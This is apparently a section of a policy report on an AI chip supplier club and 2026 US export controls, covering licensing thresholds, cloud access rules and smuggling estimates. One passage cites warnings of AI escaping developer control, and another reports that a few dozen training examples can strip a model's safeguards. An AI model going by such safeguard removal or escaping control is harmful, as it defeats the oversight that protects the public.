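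Wong offered to facilitate more American checks and promised action against companies that use Singapore to get around export controls, but he also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' controls. That is a normal position for a sovereign state, but it gives Washington less assurance than a government that enforced the same rules would.

On this evidence, the listing looks defensible. Signing a nonbinding declaration doesn't change where chips go, and a trustworthy government can still have an untrustworthy company on its territory. The Commerce Department would have to show that diversion is more likely through Singapore than through the signatories it left off the list. The phrase "higher than normal" is of little use to a listed country unless that country knows what is normal and what would get it removed.

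The rule is harder to defend where it distinguishes between companies. American companies that operate data centres in the five countries are exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). If an American firm and a Malaysian firm run neighbouring data centres with the same chips and the same kinds of customer, only the Malaysian firm's supplier needs a licence. The best justification is that American courts and investigators can easily reach the American firm, which makes it easier to punish. But an American company sold Megaspeed its chips, and one of Singapore's cases involves Super Micro, an American server supplier. Nationality is therefore a poor substitute for checking what a company does. If legal reach is the real reason for the exemption, a Malaysian firm that accepted American audits and penalties should be able to earn it too.

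Singapore began negotiating at once. On 17 November its digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access". On 1 December Jacob Helberg, who launched Pax Silica, praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted the country to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". Firms in Thailand or Brazil will benefit if the result is a standard they can also meet. But if the talks produce terms for Singapore alone, the other four countries will have a stronger complaint than they have now.

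### Similar buyers, different treatment: China

Washington also loosened its controls on China in 2026, which looks odd beside the new restrictions on a partner. Critics often combine two sets of terms when they describe this as selling chips to China for a share of the revenue.

The revenue share came first. In 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China, in return for export licences, according to Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue*. It is unclear whether those payments continue.

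The current terms for more powerful chips date from 15 January 2026. Until then officials presumed that they would refuse a licence to sell such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips, which include Nvidia's H200, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The main conditions, set out in the Federal Register and in the law firm's summary, are these:

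- Customers in the United States must have enough supply, and the exports must not take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that go to American customers for use in the United States. If American customers receive a million, Chinese customers can receive at most 500,000.
- The recipient must screen its customers and keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely.
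- A third party in the United States must test the chips.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H200 as the most advanced AI chip China can buy under licence, which suggests that the limit had not changed by late 2026.

China's terms are no better than Singapore's, since exporters need a licence for both and China also faces a limit on volume. In May 2026 guidance, the Commerce Department confirmed that companies headquartered in China need licences for advanced chips even when they buy through offices abroad (Quartz, 2026). The November rule can be read as protecting these limits, because a cap on sales to China would achieve little if Chinese companies could obtain as many chips as they liked through Malaysia.

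The two policies are therefore consistent if the aim is to control how much computing power China gets. They would be much harder to reconcile if the aim were to block sales of chips that are too dangerous to sell. A Brazilian buyer now needs permission because its chips might reach China, yet China can buy some of the same chips directly. An official can reply that direct sales are screened and capped, while diverted chips avoid both controls. But this explanation is complicated, and the revenue share makes it hard to believe.

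### Security reasons and commercial benefits

This complaint has the best evidence behind it. Whether or not selling the H20 to China was dangerous, paying the US Treasury 15 per cent didn't make the sale any safer, so security can't justify the charge. Digital Watch reports that AMD could earn up to $5 billion a year if it regained full access to the Chinese market, and 15 per cent of that would be $750 million.

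The January terms have a similar problem. Screening customers has a clear security purpose, but giving American buyers priority mainly helps those buyers. The government also raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips made abroad have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so a tariff would let the government collect money from the sales without calling it a licence fee. The November rule's exemption for American data centre companies also gives them an advantage over local competitors, whether or not anyone intended it.

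Defenders can rightly say that governments nearly always have mixed motives, and that a control can be necessary even if somebody profits from it. An airport that makes money from its security lanes may still need to screen bags. Some would add that letting China buy an older chip also serves security, because it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

The last argument would justify too much, however. If staying ahead of a competitor counts as security, so does almost any restriction on anyone who might catch up, and a promise of access would mean nothing. The San Francisco Declaration's definition of sensitive technology mentions "undue economic leverage", which allows this reading.

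Commercial terms would also weaken cooperation within the club. Digital Watch reports that critics warn the revenue share would make it harder to persuade allies to adopt similar controls. Under a no-undercut rule, a Japanese company might have to give up a sale because an American official had refused one. Japan's government would be unlikely to enforce the rule for long if American companies could pay to get around a refusal.

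### Members outside their own safety rules

At the Security Council in September, the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax". Less than two months later, the Commerce Department justified its new rule partly as a way to stop companies from "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models. Someone in Pakistan could fairly conclude that the United States considers these models dangerous when other countries build them.

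This position is coherent as a justification for export controls alone. A government can believe that a powerful model would be dangerous if a rival's army had it and useful if its own army did, without believing that the model is dangerous in itself. Nuclear-armed states have reasoned this way for decades, and other countries understand the reasoning even when they dislike it.

The defence fails for a club meant to help carry out an AI safety treaty. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the same Security Council meeting about AI that operates outside human control, a danger he said "none can contain alone". A model that escapes its developer in California threatens Lagos as much as one that escapes in Shanghai. If a club refuses chips to countries because they don't test or supervise their developers properly, its members need to test and supervise their own.

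This complaint is a prediction, because no AI club has yet imposed safety rules on anyone. It also applies to some club members more than others. Several Pax Silica members, including Norway and Singapore, supported the September call for testing and outside scrutiny of frontier models. The United States did not, and neither did China, whose calls for shared governance do not yet commit its own developers to outside inspection.

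### Which complaints a better design could answer

A club could address much of the complaint about unequal treatment by requiring members to base each restriction on published criteria about what a buyer or country has done, and to state what would end the restriction. Singapore could then compare its record with those criteria, and it would know the basis for a decision even if it disagreed. Outsiders could not check every decision, because some evidence would have to stay secret.

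Commercial motives are harder to police because outsiders can inspect the terms of a licence but not an official's reasons. Banning governments from charging for approvals, reserving supply for domestic customers or exempting companies by nationality would remove most of the evidence described above. Governments could still tax chip companies, as long as the tax did not depend on whether a particular buyer received a licence.

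The club could end its members' exemption by requiring them to accept the treaty's safety rules and inspections before they refuse to supply anyone else for failing to meet them. This requirement would be easy to draft but harder to negotiate, because the United States would have to agree and its companies have the most to lose from inspection. A club without the United States would have a better claim to fairness, but it would have far fewer chips to withhold.

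No design can remove the division between countries that have the technology and countries that don't, because any control that works will deny it to some who want it, including some who would have used it well. Suppliers can make the division smaller by controlling less, or easier to accept by offering other benefits. Bangladesh might accept those benefits. A government that wants to train its own frontier models probably wouldn't, and the club would still have to refuse to supply it if the danger was real.

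## What could an AI supplier club control, and for how long?

Refusing a dangerous buyer achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. An AI supplier club could try to control four things: the equipment that makes advanced chips, the finished chips, remote use of chips through the cloud, and model weights. It would have a much better chance with some of these than with others, because a single company makes the most important chipmaking machines, while anyone with an internet connection can download a capable AI model.

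### Few suppliers and conspicuous refusals

Belfield noted that some steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the nuclear list. Half a dozen governments could therefore cover every supplier at some steps. They could also leave nearly all of the chip trade unrestricted, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres. That estimate comes from a 2024 report by nineteen experts, summarised by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge University.

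The same concentration makes each refusal more conspicuous. A manufacturer that can't buy a machine tool from one country can try makers in several others, but a chipmaker that can't buy from ASML has no other supplier of the most advanced machines, and it knows which government said no. It will probably resent the refusal more because it is shut out of the technology altogether.

Concentration also gives some supplier governments a veto, regardless of the club's rules. If the Netherlands doesn't want to restrict sales of a machine that only ASML makes, the other members have no rival product to withhold. They can stop the sales only by pressuring the Dutch government.

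### Chipmaking equipment

Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* calls for a new club to control chipmaking equipment. Its first members would be the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, because their companies make the equipment or important parts of it.

Large shipments of this equipment are fairly easy to see. Chinese customs data showed imports of $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan. Chinese firms were stockpiling before new export controls took effect. The Dutch and Japanese governments had announced the controls that March, but Japan did not enforce them until July and the Netherlands did not until September, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS.

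They also bought older lithography machines, which did not need a Dutch export license until September 2024. They have since used these machines to make more advanced chips than the equipment could otherwise produce, by printing a single layer of a chip in several passes. Suppliers foresaw the sales but failed to stop them because they announced the controls before they were ready to apply them.

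A supplier can stop sending spare parts and engineers for a machine it has sold, though it can't take the machine back. The MATCH Act, an American bill, would restrict servicing as well as sales. The US government would have 150 days to assess whether its allies had adopted comparable restrictions. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that the bill put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

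The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). The Dutch already restrict some of this equipment, but they object to the United States deciding for them, which a club with a Dutch veto would avoid.

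Of the four, equipment is likely to give the club the most lasting control. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, expects China to have no advanced lithography machines of its own until after 2030. Until then, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, will probably be able to fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Because equipment controls slow the growth of a rival chip supply, the club's power over chips also depends on them.

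### Finished chips

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. Together they have as much computing power as 23 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. Google's chips, called TPUs, are the other large source. Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equal to another 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

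To control AI chips, the club would need the United States, Taiwan and South Korea as members. US companies design the chips, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from both South Korean companies. Without Taiwan and South Korea, the club could block Nvidia's sales to a country, but that country's own chip designer could still buy the parts.

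Chips are much easier to hide than lithography machines. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled to China. One counted chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other used the number of dealers on China's grey market and how much each one sold. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power.

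The true figure could plausibly be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. The publicly alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000. Almost nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other involving Super Micro employees, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Most of the allegations have not yet been proved in court.

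The cases also show how officials might notice a diversion. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's records of equipment at its sites accounted for only about 86,000. Customs records can also help. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Both methods reveal a diversion after the chips have gone, so the club would need Malaysia and other transit countries to help it check chips on arrival.

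Suppliers can't recall a smuggled chip, but it matters less over time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a hoard equal to 10 per cent of this year's sales would equal 4 per cent of next year's and less than 2 per cent of the following year's. A buyer that obtains chips once and is then cut off will fall behind quite quickly, unless it can make its own.

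### How many chips can China make?

China can't yet make nearly enough AI chips. Huawei, its leading designer, will make about 1.5 million in 2026, but they are much weaker than Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that the total computing power of Huawei's output will be about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projected that Huawei's output would be 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, even assuming it made two million chips, and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

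Memory is Huawei's main difficulty for now. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output, because its chips would still be weaker.

These are forecasts, and they cover only Huawei. Alibaba, Cambricon and Hygon also sell AI chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese firms' share of their home market passed 50 per cent in 2026, in a market that Nvidia once dominated. This is compatible with Huawei's small output because American export controls and Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips have held down Nvidia's sales in China. Local firms can therefore take half the market without making many chips by world standards. They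 have little to export to a Brazilian or Bangladeshi buyer looking for an alternative to the club.

### Remote access through the cloud

Companies can use chips without owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and Chinese developers rent it too. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

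None of these chips entered China, so Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves them out. The deals were also legal at the time.

In November 2026 the United States moved to close this gap abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule sets the limit at the combined performance rating of about 760 H100s. It counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two sites, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

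A cloud provider can see how much computing power an account uses and who pays for it. But the customer may be a shell company or split its work among several unrelated providers. Providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy. The club would have to rely on private companies to identify their customers, and some of those companies would lose business if they checked closely.

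Remote access is the easiest of the four to withdraw, since the provider can close the account and keep the chips. But the provider can't take back a model the customer has already trained. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so cutting them off suddenly could leave the data centre's owner with a large loss.

Controlling the cloud would require the most members. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found 30 countries where public cloud providers rented out graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand host many of these data centres, and none of them has joined Pax Silica. The United States can attach conditions to the chips it sells them without their consent, but only while they want American chips. The conditions also apply only overseas. Tan notes that renting chips inside the United States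 is not an export under current law, and a bill to change this has passed only the House.

### Model weights

The companies with the best closed models are mostly American, so the United States could control those weights almost alone. In January 2025 the Biden administration added certain closed weights to the control list, but the Trump administration never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. The US government has separately restricted particular models, such as Claude Mythos.

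A transfer of weights is very hard to detect, and nobody can reverse it. The file doesn't pass through customs, and a thief can copy it while the developer still has the original. Suppliers can reduce the risk mainly by guarding the weights, which depends more on computer security than on licensing.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a supplier club can no longer license access to it. Export control depends on a seller who applies for permission to supply a particular buyer. Anyone can download a published model anonymously and pass on a perfect copy, so every user is a potential supplier. By 2025 the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. According to Gomes, Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples could remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

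Models with published weights can also compete with closed ones. According to Gomes, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 as a rival to the leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, according to CSIS. Even if every likely club member stopped its companies from publishing weights, Chinese companies could still publish theirs.

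Keeping closed weights from a buyer therefore gains the club little, unless the closed model has a dangerous ability that published models lack. The buyer also needs hardware. A small model may run on an ordinary computer, but serving a large one to millions of people takes a data centre full of chips, and the club may still be able to refuse to supply them.

Gomes argues that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative may increase risk, because users turn to smugglers, foreign providers and unmonitored tools. He has good evidence that people evade restrictions, but it doesn't show that evasion outweighs the use that restrictions prevent. Still, it is a reason for the club to offer safe access alongside any refusal.

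### What allied governments can legally control

Most American allies have weaker export control laws than the United States, which limits how they could carry out the club's decisions. CSIS found, in a survey written soon after President Trump returned to office, that most can still control items the older clubs don't list. The Netherlands used an EU provision on public security to control chipmaking equipment in 2023, and Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licenses for 23 types of equipment. The allies' laws have larger gaps in other kinds of control.

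| Kind of control | United States | Allies that CSIS surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Listing items that the older clubs don't list | Yes | Generally yes |
| Restricting named companies | Yes, through its Entity List | The EU has no such export list; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
| Restricting unlisted items by their use | Yes, including use in making advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with a possible exception for the EU |
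| Restricting help from its own citizens and companies | Yes, including help with advanced chips in China | Under export control law, only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Controlling foreign-made goods that use its technology | Yes | No meaningful equivalent |

Allies could therefore put AI chips on a shared list fairly easily. They would probably need new laws to stop a named AI developer from buying unlisted parts, or to block an export because the buyer would use it to train a dangerous model. The choice between listed thresholds and end-use tests depends partly on the law.

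Lack of control over foreign-made goods matters because companies can move production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal and defeated much of the licences' purpose. The United States closes this gap with its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. By December 2024 it had extended the rule so far that nearly every chip in the world could count as American for some purposes.

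The United States could try to make up for its allies' weaker laws by using this rule on the club's behalf. But then it would be deciding cases for the other members, which the Dutch object to. Recent Chinese regulations also allow Beijing to forbid companies operating in China from complying with such rules, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law.

Washington has also bargained with Taiwan, which agreed in a trade agreement to write the American rule into its own law in return for better access to the US market, according to Just Security. This could align Taiwan's controls with American ones even though Taiwan has not joined Pax Silica. It is less clear that larger allies would accept the same terms.

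### What a promise of access would be worth

The fewer alternatives buyers have, the more power the club gains from refusing to sell and the more its promise of access is worth. Chipmaking equipment is the club's strongest control and gives it great leverage over China, but a promise to sell lithography machines would be worth almost nothing to most countries, because they have no advanced chip factory and no plans to build one.

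Chips are the most valuable thing the club could offer widely. Nearly every country that wants its own AI industry needs them, and Chinese suppliers currently have few to export. If Somala and Bye are right that Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030, this advantage should last for the rest of the decade. But Chinese chips could weaken the club without matching Nvidia's. A government that wants to run a diagnostic model in its hospitals may be content with chips that are four years behind, if it can buy enough of them.

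Remote access is easier for suppliers to promise and to withdraw, so buyers will value it less unless the treaty protects them from being cut off. A promise of closed weights would be the least valuable, because a country that waits can probably download a similar model. China has also offered to share its models with developing countries, which makes it easier for them to wait.

The club will therefore have more to offer in 2027 than in 2032. If governments want to use the promise of chips to persuade countries to accept limits on frontier AI, they should negotiate chip access and those limits together while chips are still scarce. If the treaty took ten years to conclude, its parties might by then be able to buy chips from other suppliers.

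### Is control worth having without China?

Supporters of controls can point to the hardware figures, since a club without China would still include the makers of nearly all the most powerful chips and of the tools needed to produce them. It could slow China's own development and prevent most other countries from secretly building a large cluster of advanced chips. Excluding China would also deny it the kind of veto that Russia has used in the older clubs.

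Sceptics reply that China, the most important country to restrain, would be outside the club. Chinese companies have trained strong models with chips they bought before controls took effect, rented abroad or, in some cases, may have obtained through smugglers. They then published many of those models. Further restrictions could also speed up China's effort to replace foreign chips, and China can retaliate. In 2025 it answered an expansion of American controls by restricting exports of rare earths. It has 93 per cent of the world's magnet manufacturing, according to Tan. The two governments later suspended these measures in a one-year truce.

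Both sides are partly right, because they judge control by different aims. A club without China is worth having for hardware, probably until at least 2030, if the aim is to limit how much computing power China and other buyers have. Smuggling reduces the club's effect, but China would presumably have far more chips without controls. If the aim is to stop anyone from building or publishing a dangerous model, the club can only delay this, since China can do both without the club's permission.

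If China joined the AI treaty and accepted its limits and inspections, it could claim access to chips under the same clause as every other party. Club members could no longer refuse it chips merely to stay ahead. They would have to decide whether a verified Chinese promise to limit frontier AI was worth giving up some of their lead in hardware, which is the main thing they have to offer China in return.

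## Should controls rest on listed thresholds or on end-use tests?

A club that controls chips can publish technical thresholds and require a licence for every chip above them. Or it can use an end-use test, which requires a licence when chips are going to a prohibited use or user, whatever their specifications. Buyers have reason to prefer a list, because they can check it to see whether a chip needs a licence. Suppliers worry that lists go out of date and that designers will make chips that fall just below the thresholds. The United States has tried both methods since 2022, and both have shown weaknesses.

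### How the American list rates a chip

The US control list covers advanced AI chips under entry 3A090, whose current thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The thresholds start from a rating called total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the product is about the same either way, and a seller can't lower a chip's rating by quoting its speed for a different number length.

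Another measure, performance density, divides the rating by the chip's area in square millimetres. This stops designers from avoiding the threshold by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. The area includes all of each processing chip, even its memory, but leaves out pieces that use an older, flat type of transistor (Morgan Lewis, *Navigating the New Export Maze*, 2024).

The list has two tiers:

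- The upper tier covers data centre chips rated 4,800 or more, and those rated 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers less powerful data centre chips if they are rated 2,400 or more with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.

The 4,800 threshold was still in force in 2026, according to the Compute Law Blog. Three Nvidia chips show how the sums work:

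| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Rating | Area (mm²) | Density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Upper |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |
| H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 = about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates a total rating of 790 million with about 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 per chip, which provides a rough check on the H100's rating.

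Nvidia made the H20 for China by disabling much of the H100's processing capacity, which lowers both the rating and the density. The H20's rating was 32 points below the lower tier's threshold, and its density was 0.3 below. Nvidia had done something similar under the 2022 version of the list, which also limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. It slowed that connection to make the H800, which it sold to China until the 2023 rule closed the gap.

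### A separate threshold for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security set a much higher threshold for the case-by-case review it introduced for China and Macau in January 2026. A chip qualifies if it is rated below 21,000 and can move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from its memory. Officials still presume that they will refuse anything faster. Sales to Chinese companies' offices in other countries face the same presumption.

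Published limits can also favour particular sellers, and the new ones seem to fit specific products. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify, and the MI325X is rated at about 20,900, less than one per cent below the limit. The easier review covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a weaker chip launched a month later would not qualify.

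The change was large. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026). The memo cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s, more than twice as many as the comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

### What chips below the threshold can do

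Because the list rates each chip separately, it takes no account of how many a buyer has. Suppose a company buys 20,000 chips like the H20, all below the threshold, and uses them to train one model:

- At full speed, 20,000 chips doing 148 trillion operations a second do 2.96 × 10^18 between them.
- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster does about 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second.
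- Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 9 × 10^24 operations.

This is nine times the limit in the draft superintelligence agreement and, by Belfield's figures, nearly half the compute used to train GPT-4. The same cluster would reach GPT-4's total in about six and a half months. If the company trained with 8-bit numbers, it could do up to twice as many operations in the same time.

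How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit on training runs. If the limit were 10^24 operations per run, the cluster would pass it in ten days. If it were 10^26, the company would need more than 200,000 of these chips to reach it in 90 days, and suppliers would probably notice an order of that size.

### How the government restricted the H20

The H20 was weak at calculation, but it could move data to and from its memory faster than an H100. Memory speed helps a chip run a trained model, and the rating doesn't measure it. The H20 also kept the fast connections that let many chips work as one machine.

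The US government dealt with this by contacting Nvidia directly instead of publishing a new threshold. On 9 April 2025 it told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, to other countries under American arms embargoes, or to companies based in any of them. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. Officials said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they told Nvidia that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future", as Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock market filing.

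*Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reports that, according to the Commerce Department, AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips also needed licences. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. Nvidia (2025) reports that it then took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that it no longer had buyers for.

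The notice worked quickly and closed a gap in the list that Nvidia had used legally for more than a year. But Chinese customers could not have known in March that their orders were at risk, and they learned of the change from Nvidia's filing. The government later agreed to license H20 sales for a share of the revenue, without having published a test for whether the danger had passed.

### Catch-all controls in the older clubs

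A catch-all control, which covers unlisted items, usually combines two tests. Under the knowledge test, the exporter must apply for a licence if it knows about the prohibited use. American rules count awareness that such a use is highly probable as knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding awkward questions. Under the "informed" test, officials tell the exporter that a particular sale, product or buyer needs a licence, regardless of what the exporter knows. The H20 notice was an example of the informed test.

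The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group both have catch-all controls, because no list could include every ordinary pump or machine tool that a weapons programme might use. Brockmann notes that many governments would rather use catch-alls and talk to companies than rush to list a technology whose important characteristics are still changing. AI's important characteristics are also still changing.

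In those clubs the prohibited use is narrow. An official applying the Australia Group's catch-all needs a reason to link the purchase to chemical or biological weapons, which treaties ban completely. No treaty yet sets an equivalent prohibition for AI. Training a large model is legal nearly everywhere, and a company doing it for a hospital buys the same chips as one doing it for an army. Until a treaty defines the prohibited use, governments have to define it themselves, and they may do so by who the buyer is.

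### The rule of 16 November 2026

The US interim final rule on remote access (RIN 0694-AK50) largely does that. US officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule applies the knowledge test to data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use listed chips to supply restricted customers with computing power above the limit, a combined rating of 12 million or about 760 H100s. A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

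Suppose a data centre in Thailand rents 1,000 H100s to a start-up in Singapore. The start-up is owned by a holding company elsewhere, which is owned by a Shanghai company. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires both the exporter and the data centre to check for indirect as well as direct ownership of this kind. The data centre may also need a licence if it finds such a customer after the chips arrive, even if it bought them from someone else. Morrison Foerster adds that building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement.

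This rule mostly tests who owns the customer, though it is called an end-use control. A Chinese company that rented the chips to read X-rays would count towards the limit just as a military contractor would. The Bureau's summary exempts only one use, commercial recommendation software of the kind that online shops and social media companies run.

The arms embargo group is also a poor guide to danger from AI. Perkins Coie listed 22 members, including Haiti, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Few companies in these countries will rent 760 H100s, but one that did would face the same rule as a company in China.

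For Singapore, Brazil and three other countries, the rule's licence requirement depends only on where the chip is going, not on what the exporter knows. American companies there are exempt but must file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-specific evidence for any of the five.

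American rules also create a problem for chip designers in the five countries. Contract chipmakers must presume that certain advanced chips are on the list until someone shows otherwise, and the November rule gives designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to show this. A Brazilian start-up with a harmless design may now find it harder to get its chip made than a German one would.

### Can a buyer predict the answer?

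Buyers have a good case that catch-all controls hide officials' discretion. Anyone can work out a chip's rating from its data sheet, so a buyer who is refused a listed chip at least knows why the sale needed a licence. But when an official stops the sale of an unlisted chip by writing to the seller, the buyer may not learn what the official suspects, or whether the official is acting on good intelligence or to help a trade negotiation.

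Suppliers can reply that lists involve discretion too, since officials choose the thresholds and the countries they apply to. The limits for China and the choice of the five countries both look like disputable judgements, but people can see them and argue against them. The November rule took effect three days after the government released it, but companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it. Nobody invited comments on the H20 notice.

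Who writes a rule also matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen a Bureau rule that the Bureau had not written. The Treasury also handles trade talks with China, so other countries may wonder whether the licensing office will apply the rule on security grounds alone.

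### Which is easier to evade?

A company can evade a listed threshold by changing the product, or an end-use test by lying about the buyer. If the seller changes the product, the buyer loses some performance and officials can see the change. Lying requires less sacrifice and is harder to detect. Tang and Tran call it "structurally very difficult" to verify what happens to chips inside China, because companies can move them after import and use shell companies to hide who has them.

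Customers can also stay under a limit by splitting their work. A Chinese company could rent just under the November limit from each of four unconnected data centres. At 40 per cent utilisation over 90 days, each could supply about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, so the four together would supply as much computing as the cluster of 20,000 H20s. Joining them into one training run would be difficult, but the company could run separate experiments at each. Experts in Tang and Tran's working group thought a customer might split a sensitive job across about ten clusters. To catch this, officials would have to set the limit at about a tenth of the amount of computing they wanted to control.

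A lower limit would cover many more innocent customers. Cloud companies would also have to compare payments, identities and the timing of work across accounts, which means collecting more information about universities and start-ups. Some members of the working group replied that ordinary research uses so much less computing power than frontier training that it could still fall below a carefully set limit.

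Checking a chip's location could reveal that it had left Thailand for China, but not that a customer in China was renting one that had stayed in Thailand. Nvidia has software that can show which country a chip is in, though for now it seems to work only on the company's newer Blackwell chips. Other prototypes can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles.

### Who bears the cost of checking?

Lists are easy to apply because the manufacturer can rate a chip once for everyone. Ownership checks have to be repeated for every customer and whenever a customer changes owner. The US-China Business Council (2025) surveyed its members, American companies that do business in China, and found that 62 per cent named due diligence as a primary difficulty in complying with export controls.

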